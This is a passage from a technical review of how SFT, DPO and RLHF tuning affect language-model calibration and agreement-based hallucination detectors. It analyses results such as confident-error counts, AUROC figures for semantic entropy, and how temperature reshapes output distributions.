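The calibration error of 0.95 probably reflects more than a change in confidence. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, and it reaches that limit when the model is always certain. An error of 0.95 is therefore possible only if the chat model's sampled answers almost always agree and it gets no more than about 5% of the problems right. Accuracy that low suggests that the model also struggled to answer hard problems immediately or to follow the requested format.

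Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version after SFT were both better calibrated than the version after SFT and DPO, which was badly miscalibrated. Liu had found that SFT and DPO removed about equal amounts of variety from models in this family. Narrower answers therefore don't have to damage calibration, which worsens when confidence rises more than accuracy does.

The effect of tuning on calibration also depends on the format of the question. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using token probabilities from one answer instead of repeated samples. Both versions were given the same two worked examples. Tuning worsened calibration on many of the measures for multiple-choice questions, but improved it on some measures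 when the models answered about 420 general-knowledge questions in their own words. Several of these measures are entropies rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, not estimates of the chance of being right, so part of any change may come from the scale.

### Why next-token training produces calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the match between a base model's confidence in a meaning and its accuracy as a by-product of the next-token loss. Suppose a model gives its most common meaning a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 0.6 would cut the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, counting only the choice between the top meaning and everything else. To get this reduction, the model only has to learn to be less confident whenever its confidence is 0.7, even if it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

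The rule multiplies the probability of every answer with the top meaning by the same factor and then rescales:

p′(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(τ(c)) if answer z has the top meaning, and p′(z) ∝ p(z) otherwise

Here c is the model's confidence in the top meaning, and the function τ sets the size of the correction at each level of confidence. Lowering confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 takes a factor of about 0.64. The formula has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with τ in place of r/β, but a correction lowers the next-token loss only if it brings confidence closer to accuracy, whereas a reward can favour an answer for any reason.

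They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no choice of τ lowers its loss. The proof looks at the slope of the loss. For a very small correction, the loss changes by the average of

τ(c) · (c − a)

where a is 1 if the top meaning is correct and 0 if it isn't. If confidence exceeds accuracy at some level of c, a negative τ there lowers the loss. If accuracy exceeds confidence, a positive τ does. The slope is zero for every possible τ only if accuracy equals confidence at every level. Because the loss is convex in the correction, a larger correction can't help either once the slope is zero.

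To argue that training reaches this point, which the theorem doesn't show, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. They support this assumption by proving weaker statements.

Whether a correction is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making "Toronto" less likely at the first token. The corrected probability of each possible next token is proportional to its original probability times

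1 + (exp(τ) − 1) · g

where g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up with the top meaning. Suppose that the top meaning is Toronto, with a probability of 0.7. A first token that commits the answer to Toronto has g = 1 and gets a factor of 0.64. One that commits it to Ottawa has g = 0 and gets a factor of 1. A neutral opening such as "The", with g = 0.7, gets 0.75, and after rescaling its probability is unchanged. To apply the correction, the model must be able to estimate g, which means predicting what it is likely to answer before it has written anything. It doesn't need to know the correct answer.

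To test this, they trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. The model was well calibrated when the add-on's predictions were close and less so when they were poor, mainly when the model reasoned step by step. This supports the explanation, but the test covered 15 combinations of model and answer style, which is too few to rule out that harder tasks worsen both prediction and calibration.

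The theory covers SFT, which uses the same loss. It makes no prediction for RLHF, DPO or RLVR, so it is consistent with their miscalibration but doesn't explain why chat models tend to be overconfident. Overconfidence fits the earlier argument that maximizing reward turns small preferences into large differences in probability. Nakkiran and colleagues also don't expect the theory to hold on TruthfulQA, because questions about common misconceptions differ from typical training data. A base model may therefore already be miscalibrated on the questions Liu used.

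### Reasoning before answering

Base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems directly were no longer calibrated when they reasoned first. At the start of a long solution, a model usually can't predict its final number, so it can't make the correction that would keep it calibrated.

The error was underconfidence, whereas most chat models are overconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its solutions to every problem and its wrong answers scatter, the vote will almost always be right while confidence, measured as the vote share, stays at 0.6, giving a calibration error of nearly 0.4. This makes the vote share a poor estimate of accuracy, but it doesn't produce unanimous wrong answers, which a detector would miss.

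Chat models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Tuning doesn't always increase calibration error in this setting. For Qwen3-14B on OpenMathInstruct-2, the error fell from about 0.20 before tuning to 0.15 after. A developer who measures poor calibration in a reasoning chat model therefore can't assume that preference tuning caused it.

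### Confident errors in five model pairs

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions, 9,758 from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. Each model gave one greedy answer to each question. As in their DPO experiment, they counted an answer as confident if its geometric mean token probability was at least 0.95.

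| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share of confident answers wrong, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the chat versions as in the base models. For example, the chat version of Qwen3-8B gave the capital of Saskatchewan as Saskatoon instead of Regina, with a confidence of 0.987. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed 493 as real mistakes, so faulty grading can't explain the increase. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose in every pair, from 0.02–0.10 in the base models to 0.26–0.40 in the chat versions.

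The increase in errors overstates how much less reliable a high probability became, because confident correct answers also became more common. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 1,885 to 5,140. The last two columns of the table account for this and show that the share of confident answers that were wrong grew by a factor of 3 to 10. That is still a serious problem for anyone who accepts answers above the threshold without checking them.

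The same counts show better ranking after tuning. The AUROC formula for unanimity, (1 + c − w)/2, works for any yes-or-no signal, so it also applies when c and w are the shares of correct and wrong answers that reach 0.95. In Qwen3-8B, tuning raised c from 0.18 to 0.61 and w from 0.004 to 0.13, so the signal's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.74. AUROC rose in all five pairs, from a range of 0.56–0.62 to 0.67–0.77. The comparison favours the chat models, because so few base-model answers reach 0.95 that a lower threshold would suit the base models better. Still, it shows that high confidence can remain a useful sign of a correct answer even when confident errors become many times more common.

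An appendix table with results for each data set contradicts the main table on accuracy. In the main table, tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in every pair. In the appendix, which replaces Mistral-Nemo with an older Llama model, tuning raises accuracy by 9 to 15 points on both data sets. The counts of confident errors also differ, so the two tables can't describe the same runs. With the appendix counts, the AUROC of the 0.95 threshold is 0.87 to 0.91 before tuning and 0.85 to 0.92 after. Neither table shows that token probabilities become much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

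### The fall from 0.78 to 0.51

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on chat models. Taken at face value, these figures mean that tuning left the detector barely better than chance. They give both figures in one sentence, without a table, and don't name the models or the questions.

The sentence follows an experiment on confident errors alone, in which Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each error at a temperature of 0.7 to see whether the same mistake would recur. They report that 68.4% of the errors recurred in chat models. According to the appendix, that figure is for Mistral-7B, and the figure for Qwen3-8B was 72.3%.

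The appendix also has the only tabulated AUROCs for agreement among samples in the original chat models, 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. They come from 500 errors and 500 correct answers per model, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. Choosing the questions this way nearly forces a low AUROC, because it removes most of the differences in confidence that a detector could use.

This effect is strong even in a best case. Suppose every answer depends on one token with a single alternative, and the chosen token has a probability of 0.95 in every wrong answer and 0.99 in every correct one. At a temperature of 0.7, ten samples would be unanimous for about 86% of the wrong answers and 99% of the correct ones. The AUROC of unanimity would be only about 0.56, even though the token probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. Huang and colleagues say they also used nucleus sampling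 at 0.9, which would keep only the top token in both cases and reduce the AUROC to 0.5.

The 0.51 may come from a set like this and the 0.78 from ordinary questions, but the paper doesn't make clear which questions were used for either number. A matching set for the base models would have been hard to build, since each gave only 38 to 104 confident errors. Because the questions may differ, the fall is weak evidence of what tuning does to a detector in normal use.

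For Qwen3-8B, the table also pairs the AUROC of 0.516 with a false-positive rate of zero at a threshold that catches 95% of errors. That false-positive rate would imply an AUROC of at least 0.95, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.

The share of recurring errors also makes a general collapse look unlikely. Mistral's 1,366 confident errors were about a tenth of its 12,971 wrong answers. If 68.4% of them were unanimous and no other wrong answers were, only 7% of all wrong answers would be unanimous, and the AUROC could still be as high as 0.96. Some less confident errors must also produce unanimous samples. But for the AUROC to fall to 0.51 on ordinary questions, samples would have to agree almost as often on wrong answers as on right ones. The experiment on confident errors doesn't show that they do.

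Agreement does seem to fail on the confident errors. On the same selected answers, the entropy of the model's final-layer token distribution had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen3-8B. This fits the earlier evidence that token probabilities retain some information when the samples no longer disagree.

### The chat template and the examples

A chat model normally receives a question inside a template, which adds markers for the user's turn and the model's reply. Base models receive plain text, often with worked examples. Comparing the two can therefore mix the effects of training and prompting. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by also giving chat models a plain prompt. The table shows the number of confident errors in each condition and how much of the increase over the base model disappeared without the template.

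| Model | Base | Chat, with template | Chat, plain prompt | Part of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

They conclude that the changed weights cause most of the overconfidence, because even without the template the chat models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The ratios are correct, but they are large partly because the base models made so few of these errors. Removing the template eliminated most of the increase in the number of confident errors in two of the three models and about half of it in the third.

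The chat models' plain prompt also differed from the base models' prompt, although the main text describes the two as identical. The base models' prompt had an instruction to answer with only the name, followed by two worked examples. The plain prompt had neither. Without examples, a chat model may answer in a longer sentence, and uncertainty about the wording would lower its average token probability. This could explain some of the drop in confident errors. Giving the chat models the base models' exact prompt would have been a cleaner test.

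Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to equal conditions by giving both the base and chat models five examples, but the chat models also received a template and explicit formatting instructions. Some of the overconfidence they found could therefore come from the prompt as well.

The size of the effect also varies between runs of what should be the same comparison. In the main results of Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768, a factor of 35. In the template test, they rose from 92 to 924, a factor of 10. Errors increased in both runs, but the exact multiple isn't reliable.

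### Answer length and training stage

A confidence score averaged over tokens also depends on answer length. A geometric mean of 0.95 requires a probability of 0.95 for a one-token answer, but a combined probability of only 0.57 for an 11-token sentence. The threshold is still often harder to reach with the longer answer, because the choice between phrases such as "The capital is" and "It is" lowers several of its token probabilities.

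Comparing the Zephyr models' confident errors at a single threshold can be misleading. Huang and colleagues report that the base model made 186 confident errors, with answers of about three tokens, while the SFT version made 13, with answers of roughly ten to twelve tokens. When they lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT version made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. After DPO, answers grew to between 29 and 41 tokens on average, and the model made 655 errors above the original threshold.

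The Tülu 3 models allow a fairer comparison of training stages, because their answers stayed at about three tokens throughout:

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Every training stage added confident errors, and SFT alone doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong. This seems at odds with the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which SFT harmed calibration much less than DPO did. The studies used different training data and measures, so both results may be right, but SFT can't be assumed harmless. The rise in confident errors after RLVR fits the earlier concern that RLVR can make answers more uniform on questions no checker has scored.

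In these results, the Tülu 3 models' short factual answers became much more concentrated after tuning. Liu saw no collapse in the same line of models, because the finished model's answers to TruthfulQA questions fell into almost as many groups as the base model's. Liu grouped these longer answers by comparing their letters, so differences in wording probably hid some of the change, although the questions were different too.

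### Llama 2 with one wording and with several

Calibration can change without a matching change in ranking, so researchers who want to know how tuning affects detection have to measure ranking on both the base model and its chat version.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested a detector on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. They used the first 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, without selecting for confidence. For each question, they drew 12 answers at a temperature of 0.6. Their detector represents each answer as a list of numbers and adds up the variances of those numbers across the samples, so answers with different meanings give a high score. They call their results calibration, but they report the AUROC.

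They also tested whether the wording of the question matters. In one condition, the model answered the same wording 12 times. In another, it answered six paraphrases twice each, again giving 12 answers.

| Questions | Wordings | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | One | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA | Six | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | One | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions | Six | 0.779 | 0.731 |

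With a single wording of each question, the detector did worse on the chat model than on the base model, by 8 points on TriviaQA and 10 on Natural Questions. Paraphrasing the questions closed about half of each gap. On the base model, the gains from paraphrasing were no larger than the variation between runs.

A chat model's answers can be nearly unanimous for each wording of a question and still differ between wordings. For example, the model might name Toronto every time when asked for the capital of Canada, but Ottawa when asked which city is Canada's capital. Twelve samples from the first wording would show no disagreement, while a mix of samples from both wordings would. The base model's samples seem to show most of the useful disagreement with just one wording.

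Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance came from differences between paraphrases, and found a larger share in the chat model. This is weaker evidence than the gain in AUROC, which doesn't depend on their formula for the share. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a small constant to the variance between paraphrases and twice that constant to the total, so it gives a share of 50% when all the samples are identical. With two paraphrases and six samples of each, a model that ignores wording should have a share of about 17%, so every question with identical samples pushes the average up. A chat model with more of these questions could look more sensitive to wording for this reason alone. With six paraphrases, where the expected share is also 50%, the difference between the two models shrank to about one percentage point.

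The low temperature may have widened the gap between the models, because lowering the temperature removes more of the visible disagreement from a model whose answers are already concentrated. With two possible answers, going from a temperature of 1 to 0.6 raises the chance that 12 samples all agree from 28% to 74% if the more likely answer starts with a probability of 0.9, but leaves it below 1% if that probability starts at 0.6. Cox and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of the two Llama models. If the models get different questions wrong, the detector has different errors to find in each, and some of the gap could come from the questions.

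Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how much each stage contributed to the loss. It is still better evidence about ranking than the fall from 0.78 to 0.51, because both versions were tested on the same known questions with the same sampling settings. A loss of 8 to 10 points is substantial, but the detector remained well above chance on the chat model, as it does in several studies that tested only chat models.

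## Where agreement still predicts correctness in tuned models

The first self-consistency detectors already worked on tuned models. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The model generated 238 Wikipedia-style articles, most of them about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The study scored detectors by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that contain an error, averaged over all thresholds. Random flagging would score 73.0. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, in which a language model compares each sentence with 20 samples, scored 93.4, while the best method based on the model's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score only to 93.6.

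Articles like these suit the method because a model that doesn't know where someone was born can choose among hundreds of plausible towns, so its invented answers rarely match. The task was also easier than it sounds, because 32 of the articles were entirely invented. When Manakul and colleagues looked only for seriously wrong sentences in the other 206 articles, the best version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for chance.

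In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six chat models: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. The questions came from five data sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic. Over the 30 combinations of model and data set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for self-assessment and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

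These figures count every wrong answer as an error to detect, including the consistent ones that the method isn't designed to catch, so they limit how common unanimous errors can have been. By the formula for the AUROC ceiling, an average of 0.79 is possible only if at most 42% of the wrong answers were unanimous, even if every correct answer was unanimous too. Farquhar and colleagues go further and suggest that arbitrary errors are the main kind, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too. That inference is weaker, since the classifier may have been poor.

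They also tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had found to be less well calibrated after tuning. They split its biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much GPT-4's answers to those questions varied. This variation predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The sample is small, but in this test disagreement remained useful even though tuning had worsened the model's calibration.

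### Trivia and medical questions in 2026

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, repeated the test on four newer, small models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410 are chat models. They list the fourth as Gemma-3-4B, without saying whether it is the base or chat version. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 and judged a separate answer drawn at 0.1. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions, and MedicalQA of medical exam questions with the answer options removed.

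| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.772 |

The average AUROC falls from 0.83 on TriviaQA to 0.76 on BioASQ and 0.70 on MedicalQA. Accuracy also falls, from 52–72% on TriviaQA to 17–23% on MedicalQA. Each figure comes from about 150 test questions and has a standard error of three to six points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But none of the 12 results is close to the 0.51 that Huang and colleagues reported for chat models.

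Phillips and colleagues nevertheless object to relying on entropy alone for selective prediction, in which a system answers only if its risk score is below a threshold. Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers, both right and wrong, were unanimous and so had an entropy of zero. No threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones, so the system cannot get its error rate below that of the unanimous answers without declining to answer some of them at random.

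Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and its samples are unanimous on 400 questions, including 60 that it gets wrong. Even the strictest threshold accepts all 400, so 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. A hospital that wants at most 5% errors can't use this detector, even though its AUROC could be as high as 0.89. Phillips and colleagues found a similar floor on the error rate for Ministral on BioASQ, where the entropy-based scores couldn't bring it down to 15% while leaving a useful share of the questions answered. Yet semantic entropy's AUROC in that case was 0.811, the highest for any of the four models on a medical or biomedical set. The next highest was 0.777.

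The objection to using entropy alone is sound, but the proposed remedy, combining it with a correctness probe, isn't dependable. The probe helped where unanimous errors were the obvious problem, raising Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.844 to 0.910. In the paper's appendix, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five of the 12 combinations and lowered it in seven. Ministral's AUROC on MedicalQA fell from 0.772 to 0.628. The general improvement reported in the paper comes mostly from adding the probe to weaker entropy scores.

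### Weaker results on some chat models

Other 2026 results are much less favourable. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on eight question-answering data sets, with 500 responses per model and data set. Semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.525 to 0.767 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.530 to 0.645 for GPT-4o-mini. On TriviaQA, it was 0.703 for Llama and 0.555 for GPT-4o-mini, both well below the values for the small models in the previous table.

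Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, was used to label answers as right or wrong, and random labelling errors pull any AUROC towards 0.5. Some data sets also contained few wrong answers, as few as 20 in 500 (4%). The formula mattered too. For GPT-4o-mini, the discrete variant, which only counts samples, beat the standard version on all eight data sets and reached 0.675, although Farquhar and colleagues had found the two about equally good.

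None of this fully explains GPT-4o-mini's results, because the average token entropy of a single answer did better than standard semantic entropy on all eight data sets, using the same marks. On SQuAD, it scored 0.748, compared with 0.602 for semantic entropy. The model's probabilities evidently contained information about errors that the variation between its samples did not. This would happen if its samples were nearly unanimous on many wrong answers, but Villani and colleagues didn't publish the single-cluster rates that would confirm it.

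### Reasoning models with a hundred samples

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) provide the broadest favourable evidence in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They tested nine models that reason before answering, from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families. All nine answered mathematics problems from GSM8K and the multilingual PolyMath, and six also answered questions from SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, for a total of 36 combinations of model and data set. For each of 1,000 questions per data set, they took one answer at a temperature of 0.6 and drew up to 100 more at 0.7. Their confidence score for the first answer was the share of the additional answers that agreed with it.

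| Confidence score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.836 | 0.090 |
| Average token probability | 0.655 | 0.197 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.635 | 0.268 |

Agreement was best on both measures. Its calibration error was only 0.037 on mathematics, compared with 0.144 on the other questions.

This result contrasts with Liu's near-chance AUROCs on TruthfulQA for Qwen3-14B, which is one of the nine models. Qwen models account for 25 of the 36 combinations. Even if agreement had a perfect AUROC in the other 11, its average for the Qwen models would still be at least 0.76. A tendency to repeat answers in this family therefore doesn't make detection fail on every kind of question.

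Two features of the experiment helped agreement predict correctness. First, it used 100 samples. About ten of them will differ from an answer with a probability of 0.9, and about one from an answer with a probability of 0.99, a difference that often doesn't show up in ten samples. Second, Zollo and colleagues judged a randomly sampled answer instead of the model's most probable one. If a model answers Ottawa 70% of the time and Toronto 30%, a sampled Toronto gets a confidence of about 0.3 and is easy to flag. Semantic entropy gives both answers the same score because it measures the spread of the whole distribution.

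Drawing 100 samples for every question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues trained a predictor that needs only one answer per question once trained. They trained it on whether two answers to the same question matched, which doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. One pair is weak evidence about a single question, but if 80% of the pairs match among questions with similar scores, the average agreement for those questions is about 0.8. The predictor's calibration error was 0.083, slightly better than that of the 100 samples, so two answers per training question were enough to correct the general level of confidence. However, its AUROC was only 0.685, making it much worse than the 100 samples at picking out wrong answers.

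The limits of the method are visible in an inequality from the same paper. Let C be the reported confidence, S the true rate of agreement, and Z equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

|E[Z|C] − C| ≤ |E[S|C] − C| + |E[Z − S|C]|

The left side is the gap between accuracy and confidence. Zollo and colleagues prove that the first term on the right shrinks as the training set grows. More unlabeled data can't reduce the second term, which is the gap between accuracy and agreement. They therefore warn that if a model is consistently wrong with high agreement, the predictor may inherit the failure.

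### What reasoning does to the errors

Reasoning could make repeated errors more common even while agreement works well overall. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered each problem eight times in both modes. The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

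C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give answer a. If the wrong answers to a problem are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six pairs match, so C is 0.5.

Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons of model and data set. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The figure also rose in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, so the increase wasn't just a result of comparing different problems.

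But reasoning also made errors rarer. The average share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37% to 14%. The remaining errors are more likely to recur, so they can be harder to detect even though the model is much more accurate. Having fewer errors doesn't by itself improve a detector's AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers regardless of how many there are of each.

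### Agents that repeat a whole task

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, applied the same idea to agents, programs in which a language model chooses a series of actions. Each agent could search for documents, retrieve one, or finish with an answer. The test used 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Four models attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

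Agents were 82% to 87% accurate on questions they approached with at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% accurate on questions they approached with four or more. For each model, the next table gives the AUROC of the best consistency measure and the share of wrong majority answers that came with consistent actions, calculated from Mehta's results.

| Model | Errors with consistent actions | AUROC |
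|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 0.71 |

The two models with the most consistent errors had the lowest AUROCs. Claude was also the most accurate of the four, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have errors that are easier to detect. The AUROCs are somewhat inflated, because Mehta chose the best measure for each model after seeing the results.

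Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, 6 to 14 points higher than a single run. Under this rule, these agents answered 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini, the rule raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, even though counting different action sequences worked better for Gemini than for any other model. Gemini's runs could evidently reach the same wrong answer through different action sequences, which comparing final answers can't detect.

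Consistency and success are correlated partly because easy questions produce both. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta found a clear correlation for Gemini, weak ones for GPT-5 and Llama, and none for Claude.

Agreement had some value on the 36 hardest questions, but far too little to justify trusting an answer. Agents were consistent in 61 cases, and the automatic marking scored 52 of them as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were marking errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 real errors, or roughly 60% of the consistent cases. Mehta also defined hard questions as those on which the four models' average accuracy was below 40%, so most answers to them had to be marked wrong, consistent or not. Under a more lenient marking rule, consistent answers to hard questions were right more often than inconsistent ones for all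 four models.

### Scattered guesses and shared mistakes

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, state a condition under which agreement guarantees a correct answer. Let q be the probability of the correct answer and b that of the most common wrong one. The wrong answers are spread out at level L if

b ≤ (1 − q)/L

If the most common answer is wrong, its probability b is at most 1/L, so any answer with a probability above 1/L must be correct. When no wrong answer has more than half of the total probability of error, L is 2 and a majority is enough to show that an answer is correct. When a single wrong answer accounts for all of the error, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees correctness.

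In the Canadian example from the discussion of rewards, the base model gives Toronto 40% and all the wrong cities together 70%. L is 0.70/0.40, or 1.75, so only an answer above 57% is certain to be right. Tuning raises Toronto to 93%, which lowers L to about 1.04 and raises the threshold to 96%. A user who still applied the old 57% threshold would incorrectly accept Toronto.

L can't be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so a developer has to estimate it on questions with known answers and hope that new ones are similar. Khanbayov and Kurban estimated it for three models that read charts, comparing answers about the same data drawn in different styles. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33 to 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75%. Half of these errors were more concentrated than the median, so a threshold based on the median would not exclude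 them all.

The condition explains much of the difference between data sets. When a model doesn't know the answer to a trivia question, its guesses often scatter across many names or dates. Each misconception behind TruthfulQA's questions supplies one wrong answer that many texts repeat. Medical exam questions may fall in between, because examiners choose topics on which students make particular mistakes. Phillips and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the lower scores on those questions.

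Wrong answers can't vary much on multiple-choice questions, because four options leave only three wrong ones, and a model may favour one of these because of its position. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. Changing the order of the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement was due to an option's position rather than its content. Althoubi cautions that students collected these data without recording the exact model versions.

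The effect of answer length depends mainly on what the detector compares. SelfCheckGPT checked single sentences, and the test on GPT-4's biographies turned each claim into separate questions, so both worked with short claims that samples could support or contradict. Zollo and colleagues ignored the reasoning and compared only final answers. All three methods kept elaboration from counting as disagreement. In long tasks, a wrong step near the start can also lead many runs to the same wrong result, and no comparison of answers solves this problem. Mehta gives this as the reason a majority vote over three runs raised the agents' accuracy by at most two points.

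The training recipe probably matters as well, but the evidence is less clear. Qwen3-14B repeated itself far more than the other chat models in Liu's comparison, and Phillips and colleagues saw the clearest cluster of unanimous errors in a smaller Qwen model. Yet semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.844 for that smaller model on TriviaQA. In the 2024 tests, LLaMA 2 Chat, which had gone through RLHF, scored within three points of Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct, whose developers described only SFT. The nine reasoning models also differ in how they were trained. DeepSeek trained its two by SFT on a larger model's answers, whereas Nemotron-Cascade went through several rounds of reinforcement learning. None of these studies varied the recipe while keeping the model and questions fixed, so they can't show how strong preference tuning must be before agreement stops being useful.

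No published test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. Mehta ran a similar experiment, but on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all date from 2025. The newest model with a published result is GPT-5.4. Pawar and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed close to chance on that model for financial summaries and handwritten cheques. Developers who want to use agreement with a current model will have to test it on their own questions with marked answers and check how often unanimous answers are wrong.

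## Raising the temperature and changing how samples are drawn

If a chat model gives the same answer in every sample, an obvious remedy is to raise the temperature until other answers appear. This needs no retraining or access to the model's weights. Whether it helps a detector depends on how tuning changed the model's output distribution and whether wrong answers vary more than right ones as the temperature rises.

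### When a higher temperature reverses tuning

Temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t, so it can undo a change that was itself a power. Suppose tuning only sharpened the base distribution by raising every answer's probability to a power γ, as typicality bias would do to answers of equal quality. A temperature of γ then restores the base distribution exactly:

(π_ref^γ)^(1/γ) = π_ref

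In the Canadian example, squaring the base model's probabilities raised Toronto from 0.40 to 0.53. A temperature of 2 returns all four cities to their original probabilities.

When responses differ in reward, raising the temperature weakens the reward's influence but doesn't remove it. If the tuned distribution is proportional to π_ref^γ · exp(r/β), a temperature of γ makes it proportional to π_ref · exp(r/(γβ)). A higher temperature would weaken the reward's influence further, but would also flatten the base model's distribution.

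Temperature also can't change the order of the answers, because raising probabilities to a positive power keeps the larger ones larger. Suppose the reward model had favoured Vancouver, the base model's least likely answer, by 0.3. With β = 0.1 and no other sharpening, Vancouver would rise from 0.10 to 0.69, and Toronto would fall from 0.40 to 0.14. At a temperature of 2, Vancouver would still lead Toronto, 0.47 to 0.21.

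### Tokens and whole answers

These calculations treat each city as a single token. In longer answers, temperature acts on one token at a time, which differs from reshaping the distribution over whole answers.

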